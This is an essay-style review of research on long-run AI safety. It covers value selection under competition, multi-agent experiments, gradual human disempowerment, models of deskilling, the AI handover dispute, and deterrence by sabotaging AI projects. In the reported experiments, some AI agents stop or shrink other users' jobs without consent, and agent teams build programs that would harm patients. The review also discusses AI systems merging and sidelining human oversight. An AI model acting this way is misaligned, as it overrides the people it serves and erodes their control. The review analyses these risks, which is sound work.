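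Agreed limits on expansion work only if someone enforces them on groups that never agreed. If enforcement removes the growth-only group's advantage in nine years out of ten, the group still grows faster than the rest by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year, and it holds half of everything after about 13,800 years. Reversing its gains is much more effective. If enforcers cut the group back to one millionth of everything each century, its share never exceeds three millionths, but the world then depends on the enforcers.

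Carlsmith finds this kind of control frightening. Enforcers might have to restrict what minds people create, how fast populations grow and where they settle, and they would need great foresight to do it well. A bad version could be totalitarian or end all learning and experiment. Carlsmith also considers whether a locust world might be less bleak than it sounds. Locusts would have to be intelligent to build spaceships, and if any intelligent mind that models itself is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures probably require restraining competition a good deal, at least from locusts.

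### Could values stop affecting who wins?

Perhaps competition will stop favoring some values over others. A patient agent can behave exactly like a growth-only agent for a thousand years and then use the resources it has gained for whatever it cares about. Humans have rarely managed this, because they die and their heirs want other things. An AI that could copy its goals exactly, using the kind of error correction Finnveden and colleagues describe, wouldn't have that problem. Competition would then reward skill and starting resources, while the mix of values stayed roughly as it was when exact copying began.

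Copying values exactly takes work, because an agent that wants its successors to share its values has to check every new design and every distant colony. Carlsmith notes that an agent that doesn't mind if its successors' values drift can skip this work. It can also adopt promising new designs before anyone fully understands them. Selection would then favour agents that don't mind whether their values are passed on, even if it were neutral between, say, valuing art and valuing paperclips.

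How much this matters depends on how the careless group's advantage changes over time. In the example above, the group's final share depends on its total advantage over all future years, much as humanity's chance of surviving depends on the total hazard. If the advantage starts at one percentage point and halves every century as checking takes fewer resources, the total is finite. The group then grows only about fourfold relative to everyone else, and its share levels off at around four millionths. If the advantage falls more slowly, to half a point after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three and so on, the total is infinite and the group still takes over, though it needs about 100 million years to reach a half share.

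Competition could therefore have almost no effect on which values survive, even if checking always takes some resources. The resources needed would have to fall fast enough, which might not happen if each new generation of AI is much harder to understand than the last. The mixed results on alignment training don't settle whether it will.

### Does competition create good values?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a more hopeful reply at the second post-AGI workshop in San Diego. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge points out that plankton have competed fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean without one kind replacing all the others. An organism has limited energy, so getting better at one thing usually makes it worse at another. And when one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection,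 because a type's success depends on how common it already is.

Competition also produced human values. Cooperative groups beat uncooperative ones, so affection and friendship spread. Anger gave people a motive to punish cheats. Later, cultures turned these drives into ideals such as justice and duty. Millidge suspects that a society of many AI systems might develop similar values for the same reasons.

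We can add Millidge's point about coalitions to the selection example. Suppose everyone else forms a coalition to slow the growth-only group, and can cut its growth rate by two percentage points multiplied by the coalition's share of all resources. While the group is tiny, the coalition cuts its growth by almost two points, which more than cancels its one-point advantage, so its share halves about every 70 years. The safe world is now stable as long as the group has less than half of all resources. If it somehow got more than half, the coalition would be too weak to stop its share from growing. If the group's natural advantage rose above two points, even a tiny group would take over.

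This stabilising feedback doesn't need a world government, and the coalition's members would have selfish reasons to join. But each would also have a reason to leave the work to others, since it benefits whether or not it helps. The members also have to notice the threat, which could be hard because the group in the original example stays below 1% for centuries.

Millidge lists several conditions for cooperative values to evolve. Agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They need to gain from trade, communicate well, and remember who cheated. Their computing power must also be limited, because an agent that could calculate exactly when cheating would benefit it wouldn't need a general rule against stealing.

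Critics of the talk doubted that competition could be relied on for this. One objected that no natural force, including competition, systematically produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed, saying that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always, and that cooperation between AI systems needn't include humans. On the first condition, a commenter responded that cooperation and goodness arose among humans of similar power, and that humanity's treatment of other animals is a discouraging precedent for how beings treat those much weaker than themselves. The discussion also covered the difference between friendship and cooperation that lasts only while it is useful. AI systems could trust each other and deal fairly without anything that people would recognise as caring about each other.

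The critics seem right about human values. Millidge's argument gives a reason to expect order and cooperation among AI systems of similar strength, which might keep the risk of war low. It gives much less reason to expect that order to preserve human potential, which is part of what "safe" means here.

The rest of *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* weakens the first condition further. Millidge argues that AI systems could cooperate far better than people by reading each other's thoughts, remembering everything and merging their goals. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer new land had to worry that the general would seize the throne, but an AI could send a copy of itself. This limit on the size of empires might therefore disappear, and a few enormous minds might absorb the rest. Competition could then restart inside those minds. Millidge compares this to cancer,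 in which some of the body's cells begin to reproduce for themselves.

### Teams of well-behaved agents

Two experiments from 2026 tested a more immediate question, which is whether AI agents that behave well alone also behave well in groups.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers), all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

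With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. More capable models didn't reliably make safer teams, and a team's behaviour on one task poorly predicted its behaviour on another.

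The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer finished its own part, and the team was less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, discover that it would harm patients, or fix it. When the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. Diffusion of responsibility explained the recommender results less well. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

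Those agents all worked for the same party. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen gave each agent its own user, and the users' requests competed for something they shared. They compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team whose agents could message each other and 7% for a team that couldn't communicate. Larger teams often stalled. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In another setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

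Some agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. This is a small example of Carlsmith's second tax, in which agents that respect others' property may get less done, although here the measured gain went to the whole group rather than to the agent that interfered.

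The failures were often easy to fix once someone had identified them. In a simulated clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments for their patients, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, higher than the 84.3% achieved with the coordinator. When four users' agents had to get software changes approved before a deadline, telling Opus 5 agents which changes mattered most worked about as well as appointing a leader.

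Neither experiment tested whether competition wears good values away. The agents couldn't reproduce, successful ones didn't gain resources for the next round, and each run ended long before selection could have had an effect. The agents also lacked courts, prices and long-standing reputations, which help human societies manage the same problems. The results are relevant to the conflicts Carlsmith is more optimistic about, where everyone could gain from better coordination. They show that agents with good values can still produce a bad result for the group, and that being able to send messages doesn't guarantee cooperation. The AI systems Millidge describes would have much closer contact than these agents did, but nobody has shown that this would solve the problem.

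Using the same model for every agent can create a problem of its own, because the agents may all make the same mistake. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents and people chose routes after receiving the same forecast about other drivers. The agents tended to react in the same way and avoid a road, which left it emptier for the people who took it. In one mixed group, journeys averaged 44 minutes for people and 80 for agents. A civilisation run by copies of a few models might make the same mistake everywhere at once in response to a shared warning, whereas a more varied population would have responded in different ways.

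The most reliable remedy in the sepsis task was an agent with both the duty and the authority to look after the whole system, which means good behaviour has to be actively maintained. Paliskara and colleagues warn that such a leader may not exist when systems form on their own, for example when strangers' agents happen to share a calendar or a budget. Someone would first have to persuade independent companies and countries to accept one.

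## Could people lose the ability to keep the world safe?

Stopping harmful competition takes someone who can notice a problem and make others respond to it. In 2026 that is usually still a person, such as a voter, an inspector or a judge. People could lose this ability just by handing one job after another to machines that do it better, even if no AI seizes power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in detail that people could lose this ability. It claims that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought to run, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI that did almost every job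 better and more cheaply would end the dependence, which would also make it harder for people to steer these systems on purpose.

### What people gain from being needed

In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies mostly produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If AI does the work, the money goes to whoever owns the AI, unless a government redistributes it. The shift away from human workers can also begin before AI is able to replace them. Students who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and more reason to automate.

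Culture has depended on people in a different way, because ideas and customs needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruined the community holding it therefore tended to disappear with it. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep spreading an idea even if it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 could adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

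States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. A government that treats its citizens badly enough can lose the loyalty of its soldiers, and judges and officials can soften a harsh law when they apply it. "Rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil, already depend less on their citizens. They can keep the army and the elite loyal by sharing the money with them, and have less need to listen to anyone else.

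This kind of leverage could vanish quickly if wages become a small share of income. Suppose a government taxes all income at the same rate and workers refuse to pay tax on their wages. If wages are 60% of income, the government has to multiply the tax rate on other income by 2.5 to make up the loss. If wages are 2% of income, it has to multiply that rate by only about 1.02.

In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but have less and less say in what happens. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. People might not resist the milder outcome, partly because it would look like prosperity for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies.

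### Why checks and balances might fail

Voters can regulate companies, and public opinion can restrain governments, so a healthy system might be able to rescue a failing one. Kulveit and colleagues reply that harmful influence can spread between these systems just as easily. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Similarly, a company that makes money by replacing its staff with AI can spend some of it on lobbying for weaker rules, which lets it replace more staff and make more money.

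A remedy in one system can also put more strain on another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. This would solve the immediate economic problem, but citizens who used to fund the government would now depend on it, just as it began to need them less. A government that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control of the government would guard against abuse of that power, but would also expose the government more to whatever was manipulating the voters.

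Checks and balances work best when the parts fail for different reasons. But companies, states and individuals are all under the same pressure to replace people with AI, because each gains from it in the short run. A vote among copies of one AI fails for a similar reason, since the copies share the same faults.

These feedbacks are reinforcing, but Kulveit and colleagues don't show that a threshold exists beyond which recovery becomes impossible. They leave the search for such tipping points to future research, so their claim that the loss could become "effectively irreversible" is based on the direction of the incentives and on how little leverage people would have left.

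### Would aligned AI warn people in time?

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its user asked. An obvious objection is that AI that really served its users would tell them what was happening and help them stop it.

Imagine that the director of a shipping company asks a loyal AI adviser whether to automate purchasing and hiring. The adviser answers that the company will go bankrupt if it doesn't, and that people will lose control of the economy if every company does. The director understands the problem but can't fix it alone. The adviser could negotiate with the advisers of every other company to limit automation at all of them at once.

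Whether this works depends on how hard such agreements are to reach and enforce. People can probably avoid the trap if agreement is easy, but otherwise they might fall into it even though they see it clearly. Competition also happens at several levels, so companies in one country might reach an agreement that collapses because their government fears falling behind another country.

A stronger version of the objection doesn't depend on a grand agreement. People own most of the world's wealth today, and each of them could have an excellent, cheap AI delegate to invest and lobby for them. They would then keep roughly the share of influence they started with, if Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption holds. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such delegates, but they also cite Millidge's warning that owners can lose their position when technology changes quickly, as English landowners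 did to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution.

The landowners had no adviser who could reliably tell them which factories to buy, so this precedent doesn't settle the matter. I think the objection is fairly strong for people who own a lot. It is weaker for the many people whose main asset is their ability to work, because a faithful representative would have almost nothing to preserve for them.

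It also matters whose instructions an AI follows. Rival factions might fight over the instructions for a government's AI, some wanting it to promote world peace and others wanting it to put the country first. The AI could follow the resulting compromise faithfully and still mostly strengthen the government that owns it.

Timing gives the objectors some support. People are most likely to slide into disempowerment if many years of widespread job losses come before any large improvement in alignment and cooperation. A world that had come safely through the AI transition would presumably have made those improvements already. But it would still have to keep people in charge for centuries while they contributed very little that anyone needed.

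### A model of skill and reliance

People who let AI do their work may also forget how to do it, and then need the AI more. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turn this loop into two equations. With slightly different letters, they are

dh/dt = h(1 − h) × [(1 − r)(1 − h) − Δrh]

dr/dt = κr(1 − r) × [(1 − h)² − (1 − a)²]

Here h is a person's skill at some kind of task, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best anyone could do alone. Reliance, r, is the share of those tasks the person hands to AI. The AI has skill a on the same scale, Δ is the strength of forgetting, and κ sets how fast habits change.

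The first equation describes skill. The term (1 − r)(1 − h) represents learning, which is faster when people do more of the work themselves and have more left to learn. The term Δrh represents forgetting, which is faster when they delegate more and have more to forget. The second equation describes reliance. People delegate more when the AI's errors, of size (1 − a)², are smaller than their own, of size (1 − h)², and less when the AI's are larger. The factors h(1 − h) and r(1 − r) keep both skill and reliance between 0 and 1.

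If a rule fixed reliance at some level, skill would settle at

h = (1 − r)/(1 − r + Δr)

wherever it started. With Δ = 2, someone who always delegates a third of their tasks ends up with a skill of 0.5, and someone who always delegates a ninth ends up with 0.8. Each level of reliance has only one stable state, so there is no hysteresis.

Once reliance responds to results, there are two stable outcomes. In one, people have full skill and delegate nothing (h = 1, r = 0). In the other, they have no skill and delegate everything (h = 0, r = 1). Between these is a saddle, an unstable equilibrium that works like a mountain pass between two valleys. It lies at

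h = a, r = (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa)

At the saddle, people practise just enough to stay exactly as good as the AI, so they have no reason to change their habits. With Δ = 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, the saddle is at a human skill of 0.5 and a reliance of 0.5/1.5, or one-third. If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead, reliance at the saddle is 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11, because keeping a skill of 0.8 takes much more practice.

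The boundary between the two basins is a curve through the saddle, and people with more skill can delegate more without crossing it. Solving the equations numerically with κ = 3, the default in Huang and Vishnoi's examples, gives the highest reliance from which people still reach full skill:

| Starting skill | AI skill 0.5 | AI skill 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 43% | 5% |

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, someone with a skill of 0.6 who delegates 20% of their tasks will reach full skill if the AI's skill is 0.5, but lose all their skill if it is 0.8. They already do better work than the weaker AI, so they delegate less and practise more. The stronger AI beats them every time they compare results, so they delegate more, practise less and never catch up. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in their model, improving the AI never shrinks the low-skill basin and can make it cover any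 given starting point.

The warning can also come late, because people who use AI do better work at first than they would have done alone, and better AI can make this advantage last much longer. Eventually, they do worse than they would have without it, though this result follows partly from the assumption that people working alone always reach perfect skill in the end and the AI never does.

This assumption is the most important one in the model for a world after transformative AI. If the AI's skill at a task is 1, meaning it matches the best people, nobody can ever do better work alone, and everyone who delegates anything drifts towards delegating everything. The model then has one basin instead of two, and it predicts that people lose the skill.

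People could still change the incentives. Huang and Vishnoi consider adding a penalty, λ, for delegating, which makes an AI's errors seem larger by that amount. With λ = 0.25, a perfect AI is as attractive to delegate to as one with a skill of 0.5 would be without the penalty, and full human skill is a stable outcome again. A professional licence that required unaided practice might have this effect, in which case people would be actively maintaining human skill.

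Huang and Vishnoi call the model stylised and haven't fitted it to data on real people. They find a similar pattern in several variants, including one in which people learn by studying the AI's answers, though the low-skill outcome is less extreme there. If this kind of learning is half as strong as forgetting, people who delegate everything still keep a third as much skill as the AI has.

### Is there a cliff at 85% of human ability?

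Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, study a similar loop and add social pressure, so that people delegate more when those around them do. Their equation for human capability, H, is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where D is the share of tasks delegated, α is the speed of learning, β is the speed of forgetting, and ε is a small ability to relearn from nothing.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 time steps at different levels of AI capability, measured as a fraction of expert human performance. With AI below 0.80, average human capability stayed above 0.80. It fell to 0.59 with AI at 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90, and to 0.05 at 0.95. They therefore place a critical threshold near 0.85. On their rough measure, which averages four professional benchmarks, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023.

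This threshold depends heavily on the simulation's starting conditions. The simulated people start with an average capability of 0.8, so AI at 0.85 is just good enough to make delegating attractive to most of them. In the version without randomness, people who start at 0.95 and delegate only 2% of their tasks keep nearly full capability at every AI level below 1. The 0.85 figure therefore reflects one simulated population more than a general limit. In these equations, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model, the stable state in which people stay skilled disappears only when AI matches human experts.

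Park and colleagues also say that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but their own equation suggests a faster recovery. With their baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03 and ε = 0.01), 100 steps of total delegation reduce capability from 0.8 to about 0.04. If people then stop all delegation, capability returns to 0.8 in about 86 steps. Starting from zero, it reaches 0.5 after about 92 steps, whereas the paper gives about 2,000. The paper's estimate seems to leave out that learning speeds up as capability returns.

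So in this model, the greater obstacle to regaining the skill is that unskilled people with excellent AI have little reason to stop using it. The skill itself isn't especially hard to relearn. Even forced practice has a limited effect. With AI at 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks unaided raises average capability by 92%, but only from 0.16 to 0.31. Requiring 40% raises it to 0.53.

### What the deskilling studies found

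Park and colleagues use four earlier studies to estimate how fast people forget. In a school experiment by Hamsa Bastani and others, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower on unaided exams than students who hadn't used it. Students whose AI tutor gave hints without answers showed no such loss. In the second study, 19 experienced doctors who examine the bowel with a camera saw their detection rate for precancerous growths fall by 21% when they worked without AI after 12 weeks of using it. In the third, people who used GPS more had larger declines in spatial memory over three years (a correlation of −0.68). In the fourth, 38% of airline pilots failed basic awareness tests in a simulator after long use of autopilots.

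The study of doctors is the closest to what the models describe, because the doctors already had the skill. The students may have failed to learn something rather than forgotten it. The navigation result is a correlation, but Park and colleagues convert it into a 30% loss of ability. They also treat a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of skill, though a pilot who just misses the passing mark may have lost much less. In each case, they choose one forgetting rate to match one number, so the model was bound to fit.

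Their larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international exam for 15-year-olds. The average score in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. The model explains 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores from 15 countries with only three adjustable parameters.

This fit provides very little evidence about whether there are two stable states. In the equation for capability, Park and colleagues use each country's internet adoption as the share of work that students delegate. They leave out the second equation, in which low skill leads to more delegation, so the fit doesn't test the feedback loop that creates the two basins. Internet use is also a poor stand-in for delegating schoolwork, especially before chatbots existed. Countries with more internet use had steeper declines, but other changes in rich countries, or poorer countries catching up,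 could produce the same pattern. Park and colleagues accept that the scores can't establish a cause.

They also acknowledge a larger gap in the current evidence, which supports their decay rates but not the existence of two stable states or a critical threshold. They call this part a hypothesis. Testing it would mean removing the AI and following people for long enough to see whether their skills recover. If people who had lost most of their skill resumed practising without outside pressure and regained it, that would be evidence against a low-skill basin.

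### Skill, bargaining power and legal authority

Even if individuals were confirmed to have a low-skill basin, that wouldn't show that a civilisation has one. Hardly anyone can design a computer chip or land an airliner, and societies cope because a few people can. A population with an average skill of 0.1 might include thousands of excellent inspectors. Keeping AI safe depends more on how many people can check the critical systems, and whether others train to replace them, than on the average skill.

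Skilled people also need a way to make others act on what they know. The citizens of a rentier state may be highly educated and still have little influence over their rulers. But shareholders can dismiss a company's directors without knowing how to run the company, because courts and banks will enforce the decision.

Legal authority therefore depends on who enforces it. James Madison, who helped draft the US constitution, asked whether "parchment barriers" would be enough to hold back the powerful. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) uses the question to open an OpenAI blog about preserving individual rights and agency. A law that let people veto an AI-run agency might be this sort of barrier if AI systems also ran the courts, the police and the treasury, because it would work only as long as those systems respected it.

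Bargaining power seems more basic, because it gives governments a reason to respect the law even when they would rather not. But people can keep their rights without much of it. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet many democracies treat them generously. Norway was already a democracy when it became a major oil exporter, and it has stayed one. Good institutions may survive the loss of the conditions that helped create them. These examples are only partly reassuring, because retired people live among working relatives who expect to retire one day, and Norway still depends on its citizens' work and taxes. No country has yet reached the point where almost nobody's work is needed.

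I think whether people stay in charge depends more on bargaining power and legal authority than on average skill, but some skill is still necessary. A minister with full legal authority who can't tell good AI advice from bad will approve whatever the AI recommends. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any longer. People might then keep every formal power they have today but be unable to use it well. AI advisers could explain a good deal, but people would need an independent way to check the explanations, perhaps by comparing advisers built by different organisations.

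### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should give up. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, people would die if it were not allowed to decide. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said earlier that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many other cases they should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

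Rivals objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, he said AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by Mills's report.

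All three executives now say publicly that people should stay in charge of society, so they disagree less than the headlines suggest. Amodei's distinction makes sense for a single decision, since letting AI drive a car doesn't mean letting it govern. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose control without deciding to let AI govern. Each task they hand over might be one that AI does better, yet together these handovers could remove the reasons companies and governments have to listen to people. Amodei named some limits, such as slowing deployments that threaten severe job losses and keeping meaningful human supervision over AI that builds more AI. Those limits would have to hold even while competitors gained by ignoring them.

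Some people in the industry think the handover will happen whether or not anyone wants it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone at a large AI company who called rule by a benevolent AI "not my preferred outcome" but couldn't see any other once superintelligence arrived. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this attitude a "silent consensus". He said in a lecture that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, even though they don't think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). That belief could become another reinforcing feedback, because people who expect to lose control have less reason to train inspectors or defend the laws that would help them keep it.

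## Could a balance between rival powers keep the world safe?

Limits on AI are easier to keep when competitors keep them too. Rival powers might hold one another to such limits without a world government if each could punish the others for breaking them. The longest test of this idea is the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia.

### Two kinds of nuclear stability

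Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* defines strategic stability as a situation in which nuclear-armed rivals have no incentive to strike first in a crisis and no incentive to build more nuclear weapons. Theorists call the first condition crisis stability and the second arms-race stability. New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area* argues for a broader definition that covers more than nuclear weapons, but the narrow one is easier to test.

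The Carnegie Endowment (2013) traces the theory of crisis stability to Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling saw that two countries could go to war even though neither wanted to, because each feared that the other was about to attack. Suppose a country scores 0 if peace lasts, −100 if its rival strikes first, and −60 if it strikes first itself, since the retaliation would still be terrible. If the chance that its rival is about to strike is p, the country loses 100p on average by waiting, so it does better to strike first once p is above 60%.

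In a quiet year, both sides' estimates of p are far below 60%. In a crisis, each side puts its forces on alert, which raises the other's estimate. Each side knows this, so the fear reinforces itself. The edge of the basin is at 60%. If striking first barely helped and scored −95, the edge would be at 95%. If it scored −20, the edge would be at 20%, and a modest scare could start a war.

Those scores depend on how many weapons would survive an attack. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo destroys it 80% of the time. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything leaves its victim with 200 missiles and itself with none. If every missile carries ten, the attacker can do the same damage with 100 missiles and keep 900. The two sides are equally strong in both cases, but they have an incentive to strike first only in the second.

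Missile defence can upset both kinds of stability. If a shield stopped 90% of incoming missiles, the other side would have to fire ten times as many to hit the same number of targets, so it would probably build more. The shield would also work best against the few missiles left after a first strike, which would make striking first more attractive. In 1972, the superpowers strictly limited such shields in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Freedman, in *Strategic Arms Control*, credits the treaty with addressing the original worry about crisis stability, but notes that traditional theory gives little guidance on how many weapons each side should have.

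### Was the nuclear peace stable?

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, argued that a country deters a nuclear attack only if it can still retaliate afterwards. He was challenging a common assumption of the 1950s that deterrence was automatic once both sides had the bomb. To retaliate, a country needs a force that it can afford to run safely in peacetime. That force must then survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy its targets despite any shelters. If the country had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of these six requirements, retaliation would work only 53% of the time.

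New weapons kept changing those chances, so each side had to keep repairing its ability to retaliate. In this report's terms, Wohlstetter was describing an actively maintained state. But the repairs could also fuel an arms race. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary on Wohlstetter's argument, concluded that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal". Two rivals can't both be overwhelmingly stronger than each other, so the race would never have ended if both had followed this advice.

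According to the Carnegie Moscow Center, the United States or the Soviet Union mistakenly believed it was under missile attack several times even after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In the best-known case, in September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused Soviet satellites to falsely detect five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one.

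Some stabilising feedbacks did exist. The fright of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 led the superpowers to set up a direct line between their capitals, and there were no more crises over Berlin. Petrov's decision is harder to classify. Looking for errors was part of his job, and officers above him might have caught the mistake, but another officer in his place might have passed the warning on as real.

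The length of the nuclear peace is also weak evidence of how wide the basin was, as were the steady trout catches in Lake Michigan. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, there would still have been a 46% chance of avoiding one for the 77 years between the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 and 2026. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 93%. The peace therefore favours the lower rate by only about two to one, although over the next century the lower rate would mean about a 10% chance of war and the higher rate a 63% chance.

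It is unclear whether deterrence kept the peace during the Cold War. In *Deterrence and the Cold War*, Lebow and Stein describe a dispute between strategists who think America's arsenal restrained the Soviet Union and critics who think nuclear weapons were a root cause of the conflict. If neither superpower much wanted to attack the other, deterrence had less to prevent than its supporters think.

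The decline of arms control suggests that much of the system needed upkeep. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and no similar treaty replaced it in the next two decades. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. That treaty reached its end date in February 2026, and its terms allowed no further extension. Some stability remains, because the world has far fewer warheads than in the 1980s and fear of retaliation doesn't depend on a treaty. But inspections and agreed limits lapsed, and nothing reliably restored them. The nuclear peace looks like a stable basin, though it is unclear how large a shock it could withstand. Hard work seems to have made it more stable, and luck seems to have kept some mistakes from leading to war.

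### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a similar balance for AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.

If one country tries to build superintelligence before anyone else, its rivals have a reason to stop it whether or not it can control the AI. If it loses control, every other country is in danger, and if it keeps control, it might become strong enough to dominate them all. Rivals can start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that doesn't work, they can openly attack its cooling systems or power plants, first with computer viruses and finally with missiles. A government that expects these attacks has little reason to start the project.

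Hendrycks and colleagues believe that countries are already in this position, because large data centres are easy to sabotage, and that governments only have to recognise it. They expect the resulting stalemate to delay superintelligence and prevent many accidents in which people lose control of AI.

Under MAIM, a country threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is complete. This works only if the project is vulnerable to attack, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack and so requires weapons that can survive a first strike. If one country learned to protect its data centres, MAIM would fail, much as a missile shield could upset nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres.

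They also want each side to make clear what it would do at each stage, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They say governments should build large data centres far from cities, develop more ways to sabotage AI without missiles, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. Inspections should help governments distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI inspectors might do this without revealing secrets, by examining a site's code and reporting only whether the site was breaking the rules.

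Hendrycks and colleagues compare this work to the "deliberate maintenance" that nuclear deterrence turned out to need, and they say the standoff "is not meant to persist for decades". So even its inventors present MAIM as temporary and in need of active maintenance. It might help a world get through the AI transition, but they don't offer it as a way to keep the world safe for centuries afterwards.

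### Would the threat work?

Sabotage works only if it comes in time. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI that does AI research without human help, which they think could squeeze ten years of progress into one. At that speed, a rival that took six months to notice and respond would face five years' worth of progress. They reply to this concern that spying is easy, since at most AI companies a spy needs only an unknown flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software. But a spy may find plenty of evidence that a company is automating research without learning whether the work has become dangerous, so governments would have to agree in advance on what counts as dangerous.

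False alarms are a related problem. Say a country watches 1,000 data centres, one of which hides a forbidden project. Its analysts have a 90% chance of flagging the guilty site and a 1% chance of flagging each innocent one. On average, they flag about ten innocent sites and 0.9 guilty ones, so a flagged site has only about an 8% chance of being guilty. Inspections could catch most of these mistakes before a country launched missiles at an innocent site, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to open their data centres.

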